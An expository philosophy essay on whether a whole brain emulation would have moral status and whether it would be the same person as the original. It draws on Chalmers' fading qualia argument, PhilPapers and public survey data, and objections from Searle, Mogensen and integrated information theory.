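# Why an emulated person may matter morally without being the same person as the original

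## Two questions about an emulated person

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a particular person's brain on a computer. Nobody has done it for a human being or is close to doing so, but philosophers already argue about what the result would be. They tend to use a case like this one. Technicians scan the brain of a man called Dave in enough detail to build a working computer model of it. When they switch the model on, someone or something wakes with Dave's memories and character and says that it is Dave. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) uses the name Dave and calls the emulation DigiDave. Dave, the biological person whose brain was scanned, is the original.

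One question is whether DigiDave matters morally. Would it be wrong to torture it, or to delete it when the clinic runs short of storage? A different question, easily confused with the first, is whether Dave has survived. When he lay down, was he about to wake inside the computer, or was somebody else about to wake there with his memories?

### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a computer model that matches a brain's outputs without working as the brain works, and "emulation" for one that gets the same outputs by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may pick up the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably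 make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory, in the same trace that the brain used, or report that there was nothing there. DigiDave therefore differs from a chatbot with Dave's manner, because whatever went on in Dave between hearing a question and answering it also goes on in DigiDave.

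In the ideal case that Chalmers describes, each neuron in Dave's brain has a corresponding computational element with exactly the same inputs and outputs, and so does any other part of the brain that matters. The system has artificial eyes, ears and limbs, or lives in a virtual world. No such system can exist if neurons do anything that a computer can't calculate. No one knows which parts of the brain matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that a model might have to include things such as glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones and signalling peptides. They also point out that a model can meet the definition of an emulation and still be a poor one, whereas the philosophical case assumes a good one.

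There are three main routes from a brain to an emulation, and the route affects whether Dave survives. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer. This destroys Dave's brain, and many people expect it to be the first route that works. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could read individual synapses (the junctions between neurons) while leaving the brain intact, and no such scanner was in prospect when Chalmers wrote. Dave would get up afterwards and go home, and two people would then have a claim to his name, DigiDave and the living man, whom Chalmers calls BioDave. Philosophers call it branching when one earlier person has two or more later continuers at the same time.

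In gradual uploading, tiny machines attach themselves to Dave's neurons, learn what each one does, and replace the neurons one at a time while he carries on with his life. Chalmers imagines a version in which silicon circuits replace one per cent of the brain every month. After a hundred months, none of the biological brain is left, and Dave may never have noticed a change.

None of this is possible yet even for a fly. Complete connectomes, which map a brain's wiring down to single synapses, exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and the largest piece of human brain imaged at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have run a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, in a virtual body, but according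 to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it had not released the part that joins the brain to the body. After a new fly connectome set off a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked into how they worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit these. Lifelike movement doesn't prove much either. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how he and three colleagues joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got very realistic fly walking from a biologically meaningless combination. The web edition of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives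 a fruit fly about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", and in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, someone who co-wrote the 2025 report also expects it within decades, not years.

### Whether DigiDave counts

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this means there are moral reasons to treat the being in some ways and not in others, for its own sake and regardless of the effects on anyone else. Reasons that depend only on the effects on other people don't give DigiDave moral status. For example, Dave's widow might be heartbroken if the clinic deleted DigiDave, or tormenting it might make the staff callous towards their patients. These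 would be good reasons to leave DigiDave alone, but they would apply equally if it had no inner life. For many philosophers, the test is whether someone who tortured DigiDave would wrong DigiDave.

For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they bring about, a being has moral status if its pleasure and pain count toward that total. Other philosophers think that moral status also gives a being protections, which can forbid the action that would produce the most welfare. Some of them speak of full moral status, the highest degree. Others may not kill, experiment on or hurt a being with full moral status except in very special circumstances, and saving several beings of the same status is not normally special enough. If DigiDave has full moral status, the clinic may not delete DigiDave to make room for two more emulations. All beings with full moral status have equal status, so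 DigiDave would then have as strong a claim against deletion as Dave has against murder.

Philosophers usually look to a being's capacities to decide whether it has this standing, and they would do the same for DigiDave. One such capacity is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, and some philosophers give every sentient being at least some moral status. Another is self-awareness, which Michael Tooley understood as awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states. A third is agency. Kant based the dignity of rational beings on autonomy, their capacity to set their own ends by reasoning about what to do, and later writers have proposed the capacity to value things or to care about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a being of any type could in principle have the more sophisticated capacities. Other accounts count membership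 in the human species, and it is not obvious that DigiDave is a member.

Much of the disagreement about emulations is about consciousness. Biological theorists of consciousness think that nothing nonbiological can have experiences. Functionalists think that the right causal organisation is enough, whether in neurons or in silicon, and Chalmers leans towards this view. If moral status depends on experience, whether an emulation has moral status depends largely on which view is right.

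### Whether DigiDave is Dave

People use the words "the same" in two senses. Two new copies of a paperback are the same book in that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. They are still two objects, so if one falls in the bath, the other stays dry. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. The swollen copy that comes out of the bath is numerically identical to the crisp one that fell in, although it looks very different. Ordinary talk about people mixes up the two senses. When friends say that Dave has been a different person since his divorce, they mean that the same man has changed.

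If the scan works, DigiDave is very like Dave in memory and character. But Dave's survival depends on numerical identity over time, which means that a later person is the same one as an earlier person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes what makes them the same person from the evidence that they are. A court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that the man in the dock committed the crime, but having those fingerprints isn't what makes him that man, since he could lose his fingers and live. Memory is evidence of identity in the same way. In ordinary life, the person who remembers Dave's wedding as the groom also has Dave's body, so nobody has to decide whether memory or body counts for more. Somebody does have to decide in DigiDave's case, because he has the memories without the body.

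Theories of personal identity fall into three broad families. Psychological theorists hold that Dave is whichever later being inherits his mental life in the right way. Biological theorists hold that he survives as long as his living organism does or, in some versions, his living brain. Further-fact theorists hold that being Dave is something beyond psychological and biological continuity, which are at best good evidence for it. The nearest position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is anticriterialism.

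Psychological theorists now explain "inherits in the right way" as psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character in which later states depend causally on earlier ones. A simpler test uses memory alone, so that a later person is Dave if that person remembers Dave's experiences. This test leads to a contradiction. Suppose a student pays a library fine, the middle-aged lawyer she becomes remembers paying it, and the old woman the lawyer becomes remembers the lawyer's career but nothing from her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. That cannot be right, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The memory test also implies that nobody exists during dreamless sleep. Psychological continuity avoids both problems, because the old woman is linked to the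 student through the lawyer, and Dave asleep is linked to Dave awake by the beliefs that last the night, as most of his do.

These theorists disagree about how earlier mental states must cause later ones. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could move between bodies if a machine copied the whole mental contents of one brain into another. Peter Unger denied this. DigiDave's memories came through a scanner and a file, so the dispute bears on whether DigiDave is psychologically continuous with Dave in the sense required for being the same person.

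A further question, which Dave would probably ask in the waiting room, is whether he has reason to look forward to DigiDave's future as his own. If DigiDave will wake in terrible pain unless Dave pays a large sum beforehand, a kind Dave might pay, as he might to spare anybody that pain. But would a wholly selfish Dave still have a reason to pay? Philosophers call this the question of what matters in survival, meaning whatever relation to a future person justifies caring about that person's future as one cares about one's own. The natural candidate is identity, in which case Dave should pay if DigiDave will be Dave and can otherwise keep his money. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended the importance of identity, while Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity can provide what matters even without identity.

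### The answers people give

The two questions about DigiDave can have different answers because they involve different doubts. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, lists three claims that anyone who believes in survival by uploading has to accept: that computers can think and be conscious, that a scan can capture enough of an individual brain, and that the person survives the process. He then imagines a future in which everyone accepts the first two and conscious computers already have rights. People there could still wonder whether uploading preserves the person or only makes a very good copy.

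John Searle's doubt arises much earlier. He argued that a computer cannot consciously think merely by running a program. Someone who agrees, and who also bases moral status on consciousness, will probably answer no throughout. Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. Their answer depends on whether the scan destroys Dave's brain. If it does, DigiDave is the closest continuer, but if BioDave survives the scan, he is closer.

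| Does DigiDave have moral status? | Is DigiDave Dave? | Should Dave look forward to DigiDave's future as his own? | Who tends to answer this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Those who think that only living things can be conscious and that moral status depends on consciousness |
| Yes | No | No | Biological theorists of identity, and some further-fact theorists, who grant that a computer can be conscious |
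| Yes | Yes | Yes | Psychological theorists who grant the same and accept a scan as the right kind of cause |
| Yes | Yes if the scan destroys the brain, no if BioDave lives | Usually the same as for identity | Closest-continuer theorists |
| Yes | No, at least when BioDave lives | Yes | Those who follow Parfit |
| No | Yes | Hardly | Almost nobody |

Chalmers allows for the case in the last row, where a person might in some sense go on existing as an emulation with no consciousness. But he calls this at best a "zombified existence", and it is hard to see what Dave would have to look forward to in it.

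Some philosophers do not fit neatly into any row. Walker uses the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies. He thinks that uploading loses the token, this particular Dave, but preserves the type, and that it can still be worthwhile. Chalmers has no settled view on identity. He leans towards thinking that Dave survives even destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it himself. He would be happy to accept gradual uploading if the alternative were staying in an ever slower biological body.

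## What surveys and experiments show about the two judgments

Chalmers hesitates about destructive uploading, but he is more hopeful than most philosophers. In autumn 2020, he and David Bourget invited 7,685 academic philosophers worldwide to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One question asked whether a person survives or dies when a digital emulation replaces their brain. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,016 who answered, 54.23% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27.46% accepted or leaned towards "survival".

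So doubt about identity is common, at least among philosophers. It is harder to tell how many of the doubters would still grant DigiDave moral status, because the survey had no question about that. The closest question was about which groups have some conscious members, and the groups listed included "future AI systems".

### What philosophers think

| Question | Number answering | Accept or lean towards |
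|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading (a digital emulation replaces the brain) | 1,016 | Survival 27.46%, death 54.23% |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | 1,575 | Survival 35.24%, death 40.06% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | 1,092 | Yes 39.19%, no 26.83% |
| Personal identity | 1,615 | Psychological view 43.65%, biological view 19.07%, further-fact view 14.86% |

The remaining philosophers were undecided, combined several answers, rejected the question or preferred some other view.

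More philosophers accept than reject that some future AI systems will be conscious, and slightly more accept this than think that some flies are conscious (34.52%). Only 3.39% thought that some AI systems of 2020 were conscious. But the question covered future AI in general, so the answers don't show what philosophers think about emulations. Someone might expect a working model of a brain to be conscious, but no other kind of computer program, and could reasonably hesitate over the general question. Consciousness is also not the same as moral status, which some philosophers tie to agency or self-awareness instead.

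The totals also don't show how individual philosophers combined their answers. Suppose the same people answered both questions. Since 39.19% accept conscious future AI and only 27.46% think that people survive uploading, at least about 12% accept the first without accepting the second, and the true figure could be much higher. But everyone in that group could be undecided about uploading, so the totals don't guarantee that any philosopher both accepts conscious future AI and thinks uploading is death.

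Among 768 philosophers, the correlation between attributing consciousness to AI and believing in survival by uploading was 0.36. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two answers always rise and fall together, and 0 that they have no such tendency. Philosophers who expect conscious machines are thus somewhat more likely to think that Dave would survive. Reducing each answer to yes or no and applying this correlation to the totals gives about 19% of philosophers who accept both claims and about 21% who accept conscious AI but not survival. This calculation is crude, because the published correlation uses finer scales and a smaller set of respondents, but it suggests that philosophers who believe in conscious machines are split roughly evenly on whether a person would survive uploading.

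Doubt about machine consciousness probably doesn't explain most of the denials of survival either. In the standard teletransporter story, a machine records the exact state of a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy from new matter at the destination. The person who steps out has an ordinary biological brain, so there is no special reason to doubt that they are conscious. Yet 40.06% of philosophers answered "death", and the figure for uploading was 14 points higher.

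People also tend to answer the two questions the same way. Among the 806 philosophers in the comparison, the correlation between believing that a person survives teletransportation and believing that a person survives uploading was 0.65, one of the strongest in the survey. Most of those who think uploading kills seem to already think that being rebuilt kills, whatever the new body is made of.

The extra 14 points may well come from doubts that computers can have minds. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and his answers pass for those of a native speaker. When asked whether there is any understanding of Chinese here, 67.12% of philosophers said no and 17.85% said yes. The extra points could also come from philosophers who accept that DigiDave is conscious but think the change from flesh to silicon makes survival less likely,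 as a biological theorist of identity might well think. The survey can't separate the two reasons.

Enthusiastic volunteers didn't create the majority for "death" on the uploading question. Every participant got the teletransporter question, but many answered the one about uploading only because they had volunteered for extra questions, so Bourget and Chalmers looked separately at the philosophers for whom it was compulsory. Of these, 51.7% answered "death", compared with 49.4% of everyone who saw the question. (Both figures are lower than 54.23% because they count people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic.) The survey may still overrepresent some kinds of philosopher, since fewer than a quarter of those invited finished it, and specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were more likely to take part than historians of philosophy.

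The answers on personal identity are more puzzling. The psychological view is the most popular theory and the one most favourable to DigiDave's claim to be Dave. It is accepted by 43.65%, but only 27.46% believe in survival by uploading. If the same people again answered both questions, at least 16% must hold the psychological view without accepting that Dave survives. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.36.

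A psychological theorist could deny that DigiDave is Dave for either of two reasons. Some may think that a computer has no mental life, so Dave's can't continue in one. They would probably deny DigiDave moral status as well. Others may think, as Unger does, that a scan is the wrong kind of cause for psychological continuity. They could still say that DigiDave has a mind as rich as Dave's and deserves the same protection. Only the second group clearly fits the claim that people grant an emulation moral value while doubting that it is the original person, and the survey doesn't show how large that group is.

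The choice between "survival" and "death" also doesn't fit some positions well. A follower of Parfit might choose "death" while thinking that uploading is about as good as ordinary survival. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 4% said there was no fact of the matter and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. The question also leaves out whether the replacement is sudden or gradual, which matters to Chalmers and may matter to others.

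Specialists don't differ much from their colleagues. The post gives figures for a narrower group of departments, chosen to match those in a 2009 survey. In that group, 52% of philosophers of mind answered "death" and 34% "survival", compared with 54% and 28% of philosophers generally. Among philosophers of cognitive science, half accepted conscious future AI, but only 35% thought that people survive uploading. Decision theorists were the exception, with 42% (five people) for survival and 8% (one person) for death, but there were only twelve of them.

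Opinion on the teletransporter changed little between Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 and 2020 surveys. In the comparable departments, 36.2% chose survival in 2009 and 36.0% in 2020, while the share choosing death rose from 31.1% to 34.3%. The 2009 survey did not ask about uploading, so there is no trend to report on that question.

### What the public thinks

For the general public, the better evidence is about moral concern. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report results from a survey of American adults that they ran in 2021 and repeated in 2023. Each time they recruited a new sample to match the population in age, income, education and so on. They asked how much moral concern people thought they should show for eleven kinds of robot or AI, on a sliding scale from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). These are the averages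 for the 1,169 people who took part in spring 2023:

| Type of robot or AI | Average concern (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 |
| Machine-like factory production robots | 2.78 |
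| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 |

Brain copies received the most concern, and concern for them had risen significantly since 2021, as it had for every other type except video game characters. Americans evidently see some moral difference between an emulated person and a cleaning robot. But companion robots, which merely look and behave like people, received nearly as much concern as exact copies of human brains, which suggests that many people were responding to human likeness in general. Few were probably thinking about whether the causal organisation of a brain is enough for consciousness.

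Virtual avatars rank near the bottom, which suggests the same thing. An emulation living in a virtual world would presumably appear there as an avatar. If DigiDave lived like that, he would fit both the first description and the tenth, and people's concern for him might depend on which one they had heard.

The scale also has no point that means "no moral concern at all", and the list doesn't include an ordinary human being for comparison. So we can't tell from an average of 3.43 whether people think a brain copy has full moral status, or any. Anthis and colleagues deliberately didn't explain the eleven types, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether an exact digital copy of a brain would feel anything.

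That assumption probably matters a great deal. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues gave separate samples the same statements about either robots and AIs in general or only sentient ones. When the statements were about robots and AIs in general, 46.2% agreed that it is wrong to physically damage them without their consent, compared with 65.1% when they were about sentient ones. Agreement that they deserve respect was 55.7% in general and 71.1% for sentient ones. A survey that stipulated that DigiDave was conscious might well find more concern for him than the ratings for brain copies suggest. That concern might still fall short of equality, since only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

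None of these ratings shows whether people think the copy is the person copied. Anthis and colleagues also collected attitudes to uploading human minds, but people can approve or disapprove of a technology for reasons unrelated to identity. The direct test would be to describe an emulation to one group of people and ask them whether it would be wrong to delete it and whether it is the person who was scanned. Of these two questions, the philosophers' survey covers only identity, and the ratings of brain copies, which come from a different population, cover only moral value. Together, they make it plausible that many people think an emulation has moral value but doubt that it is the original person, though they don't establish how many.

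### Would people do it?

Another approach is to ask whether people would want to be uploaded. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, built a website about two fictional uploads, with clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Thornton and colleagues had found in earlier work that people reacted strongly for or against uploading and were reluctant to consider the other side, and they hoped that stories would help. In *Upload*, a young software developer dies after a car accident and lives on as an avatar in a luxurious virtual world. The hero of *Soma* has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes as an upload in 2104, in an undersea facility. The 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on the site and answered questions along the way.

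Before the stories began, participants on balance slightly favoured uploading. Just over half wanted a physical body afterwards, and many of the others said it would depend on the body. A robot body had limited appeal, and life as an avatar was the least popular choice. Thornton and colleagues also report that more people said they would upload if their body was dying than had said so a few years earlier.

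A dying person has very little to lose, so that last result doesn't necessarily show growing belief in survival. If Dave has a week to live and thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will wake as DigiDave, uploading may look like a good bet. He might also do it for his family's sake, without expecting to wake at all. The benefit that participants mentioned most, a continued connection to loved ones, is also ambiguous. Dave might hope to go on seeing his wife, or only that she will have somebody to talk to. Asking healthy people whether they would upload tomorrow would better test whether they expect to survive.

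People who work in biostasis, the practice of preserving the dead for future revival, have thought harder than most about whether an emulation would bring the patient back. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 22 of 46 invited practitioners answered between April and June 2025. Most of the 22 had at least ten years' experience in the field. Of the ways to revive someone preserved by today's methods, they judged whole brain emulation most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed about whether it would be genuine revival.

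Seventeen of 21 biostasis practitioners said that being able to trace the connections between neurons in a preserved brain would convince them, with more than 95% confidence, that it still held what is critical for personal identity and most long-term memories. Yet some thought that a record of all this might not be enough to bring the patient back. The group is very small, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic about biostasis than scientists generally. Their doubts are more telling because they have good reason to want emulation to count as revival.

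### Why people might doubt that an emulation is the original

Some people must see nobody in the computer who could be Dave because they don't believe in conscious machines. As a general explanation, though, this fits poorly with the teletransporter answers. It would also predict low concern for digital copies of brains, but Americans put them at the top of the list.

A better candidate explanation is that people are suspicious of copying itself. Both the teletransporter and uploading destroy a body and produce something that resembles it, and many people may regard the product as a replacement however good the likeness. That would explain why answers to the two questions correlate so closely. People could still care about the replacement for its own sake, as they would care about Dave's identical twin without mistaking him for Dave. The surveys don't show what bothers people about copying,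 though. It might be the destruction of the old body, the new material, or the thought that the machine could have made two. The wording could also matter, since calling something a "copy" implies that it isn't the original.

Thornton and colleagues review two studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, from 2018 and 2021, of who approves of destructive uploading. People who were anxious about death tended to be more accepting of it, as did people who knew a lot of science fiction. Wishful thinking therefore seems to make people more willing to believe they would survive the procedure. If so, fear of death can't explain why so many people doubt it.

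Laakasuo and colleagues also found some indication that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. This is surprising, because someone who thinks destructive uploading kills the patient should see volunteering for it as close to suicide. Perhaps these participants saw uploading as a way to avoid dying. However, the samples were disproportionately well educated, and approval of a procedure is at best indirect evidence of what people think happens to the person who undergoes it.

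## Whether an emulation would have moral status

Public concern for digital copies of human brains doesn't show that the copies would deserve it. The usual argument for DigiDave's moral status is that he would be conscious, and that a conscious being with a mind like Dave's matters as much as Dave does, whatever it is made of.

No instrument can detect consciousness, and Chalmers thinks that even a complete physical description of a mouse would leave open whether it is conscious. He admits that nobody knows how a silicon chip could produce experiences, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do either. He thinks we should presume that both can until someone finds a difference between them that would explain why only one can.

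### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also has an argument that goes beyond this presumption. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he begins by supposing something he rejects, that a silicon machine could have exactly the same functional organisation as a human brain and yet have no experiences. ("Qualia" means what experiences are like for whoever has them.) A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. It doesn't include the material the parts are made of.

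We can imagine Dave at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals around it into digital ones and back again. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, connects the two chips directly, and continues until no neurons are left. Dave's behaviour never changes, because each chip does its neuron's job. But if the finished machine has no experiences, as we supposed, Dave's consciousness must have disappeared at some point.

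Dave's visual experience might have vanished all at once. In that case, the surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping a single neuron with its chip. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and there is no reason for the jump to come when half the brain is silicon rather than three quarters. The surgeon could also replace the crucial neuron piece by piece, and then whether Dave had any visual experience would depend on a few molecules.

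Consciousness might instead have faded. Chalmers calls the halfway patient Joe. Where Dave saw bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is only a twinge. But he has the same functional organisation as Dave, so he still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He apparently believes what he says, so although he is awake, attentive and rational, he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. When experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, people also function less well, and they don't usually insist that they are wide awake. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

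That leaves the third possibility, that consciousness stays throughout. The finished machine is then conscious, contrary to what we supposed. Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved this. An opponent can still accept sudden disappearance or fading, but Chalmers argues that both are less plausible than they first appear.

John Searle described a version of fading in which the patient knows that his experience is fading. As silicon replaces his neurons, he notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the horrified thought has no place in the brain to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying himself, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the panic to the chips.

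If the argument works, it shows that the finished machine has experiences, but not that they are like Dave's. This matters morally because we could hardly know how to treat DigiDave if what he called agony felt to him like warmth. Chalmers therefore offers a second argument. Suppose silicon and neurons produced different colour experiences. A surgeon could install a silicon copy of part of Dave's visual system beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip would change whether the apple on Dave's desk looked red or blue to him, yet he would never notice, even while staring at it. Chalmers thinks this is absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could well miss such a change. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers himself now considers the fading argument the stronger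 of the two.

Chalmers concludes from the two arguments together that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causal organization have the same conscious states, whether the pattern is in neurons, silicon or anything else. Only some properties are invariant in this way. A simulated computer is a computer, for example, but a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. If consciousness is an organizational invariant, a good enough emulation of Dave has the same kinds of experiences as Dave, including pain.

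Chalmers also predicts that partial uploads will convince most people that uploads are conscious. Once people have friends and relatives with some silicon in their heads who behave as they always did, doubting that those friends are conscious will seem like doubting that people of another ethnicity are. He may well be right about what people will believe, but their belief would be poor evidence, since the chips guarantee that Dave will say he is conscious whether or not he is.

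### From consciousness to equal standing

If Chalmers is right that DigiDave is conscious, two principles in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* would imply that DigiDave has full moral status. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

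Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that what a being is made of does not in itself affect its moral status. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, since on their view silicon and carbon matter no more in themselves than skin colour does. They also argue that how a being came to exist does not in itself affect its status, and point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. So it shouldn't count against DigiDave that he began as a file in a clinic. They give any sentient being some moral status, and full status to one that also has the self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons of a normal adult. If the emulation is a good one, DigiDave has all three traits.

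Both principles are conditional, and neither implies that a computer could be conscious. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, a child develops without a brain because of something done during pregnancy. The child's moral status differs from that of other children because it has no mind, and the cause of its condition is irrelevant. Searle could accept both principles and still think that DigiDave is only a program. To reject the first principle, someone would have to say that one being's agony could count for less than another's because it happens in silicon, even if their minds worked in exactly the same way and the agony felt exactly the same. Philosophers who give weight to membership of the human species need not say this. They often bring in species to secure the status of infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and they can do that without denying equal status to nonhumans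 who have all the usual mental capacities.

Equal status doesn't mean that everyone owes DigiDave the same things. Parents have duties to their own child that they don't have to an exactly similar child next door, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that the makers of an artificial mind may have special duties to it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that we would probably owe human-grade AIs more than we owe human strangers. If so, the clinic may owe DigiDave more than it owes a passer-by.

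DigiDave's speed could matter too. If he runs a thousand times faster than a brain, an hour of pain on the clinic's clock lasts about six weeks for him. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that the duration he experiences is what counts morally. If so, DigiDave could have a far more urgent claim to a painkiller than Dave, even if they have the same moral status.

### The case against consciousness in a computer

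Searle thought that a system of water pipes or wind machines could have the same organisation as a brain and obviously wouldn't be conscious. Ned Block made a similar point about the population of China, organised so that its people play the part of neurons. Chalmers answers that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons would produce consciousness, yet they do. He doesn't trust intuition much in either case, and he seems right not to. But biological theorists don't rely only on such intuitions.

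Mogensen suggests that consciousness could be a particular kind of organisation of nerve tissue specifically, just as water is the liquid form of H2O. A liquid made of different molecules wouldn't be water, even if it were clear and quenched thirst. He then shows how someone who believes this can escape Chalmers's argument. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game depends on a pattern of activity across his whole brain. As chips replace his neurons, the pattern stays the same, so Dave never has a different, dimmer experience. It only becomes less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. There is no particular neuron whose replacement turns the brain into something else, just as there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald.

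On this account, Joe never sees tepid pink. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So he isn't a rational person who is wrong about his own dim experiences, and there is no single neuron whose replacement ends consciousness. But the account also implies that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a half-replaced man feels anything when a surgeon cuts into him. This is hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than the alternatives. Mogensen calls his two assumptions, about vagueness and about whole-brain patterns, plausible but controversial. Even if they are true, they let biological theorists resist the argument but give no reason to think that silicon can't be conscious.

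Massimo Pigliucci, who replied to Chalmers in the same book, has more practical doubts, which Danaher describes in a review for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology. Pigliucci points out that a computer model of photosynthesis doesn't turn sunlight into food, and he suspects that a model of a brain would similarly fail to produce consciousness. Chalmers would say that this assumes consciousness is like wetness and not like computing, and that the replacement argument gives us reason to think otherwise. The comparison therefore adds little for anyone who accepts that argument.

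Pigliucci's point about chemistry is harder to answer. Neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and he doubts that a very different material could do all this. Experiments would have to show whether silicon could. Danaher agrees that the chemistry is a serious obstacle. If engineers copy everything in the brain, they have only made another biological brain, but if they leave something out, it may be something consciousness depends on. They can check that an artificial heart works by watching it pump blood, but they have no such test for consciousness.

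Chalmers replies that if no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon machine has a brain's functional organisation, and his principle is only about machines that have it. That is correct, but it doesn't help DigiDave much, because the principle could then be true without applying to anything a clinic could build.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, provides a different objection. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts, taken together, affect one another in ways that the separate parts don't. Only the hardware matters, whatever program it runs. Tononi and Christof Koch infer that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain. They allow that a silicon machine might be conscious if its physical components were connected like neurons.

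A defender of integrated information theory could therefore agree that Dave stays conscious throughout the surgery, which ends with a head full of chips wired together like neurons. She could still deny that a program on the clinic's server is conscious. Chalmers tries to extend the argument to such programs with a further series of replacements. Suppose that a tiny person takes over the job of each neuron. Some of the tiny people then take over the others' neurons as well, keeping written records of them, until one person does all the work with a pile of records. This is roughly how a single processor works with its memory. Chalmers thinks that consciousness would survive here too, as long as the causal organisation did.

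The defender will say it didn't, because the parts now affect one another only through the one worker. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* similarly distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which also shares the relevant physical properties and causal processes. Whether DigiDave is conscious may thus depend on whether a pattern of causes counts as real when it exists only in a running program. Chalmers needs such a pattern to count as real, but the surgery alone doesn't show this.

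If any of these objections is right, and if moral status requires consciousness, then DigiDave has no moral status and Dave hasn't survived in any sense he would care about. People who hold this view answer no to both the question of moral status and the question of survival, so they have no difference between their answers to explain. Someone who thinks that reasoning and agency are enough for moral status, even without experience, could still hold that DigiDave matters morally although Dave hasn't survived. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise the possibility of a person with no experiences, and say that the moral status of such a being has received little attention.

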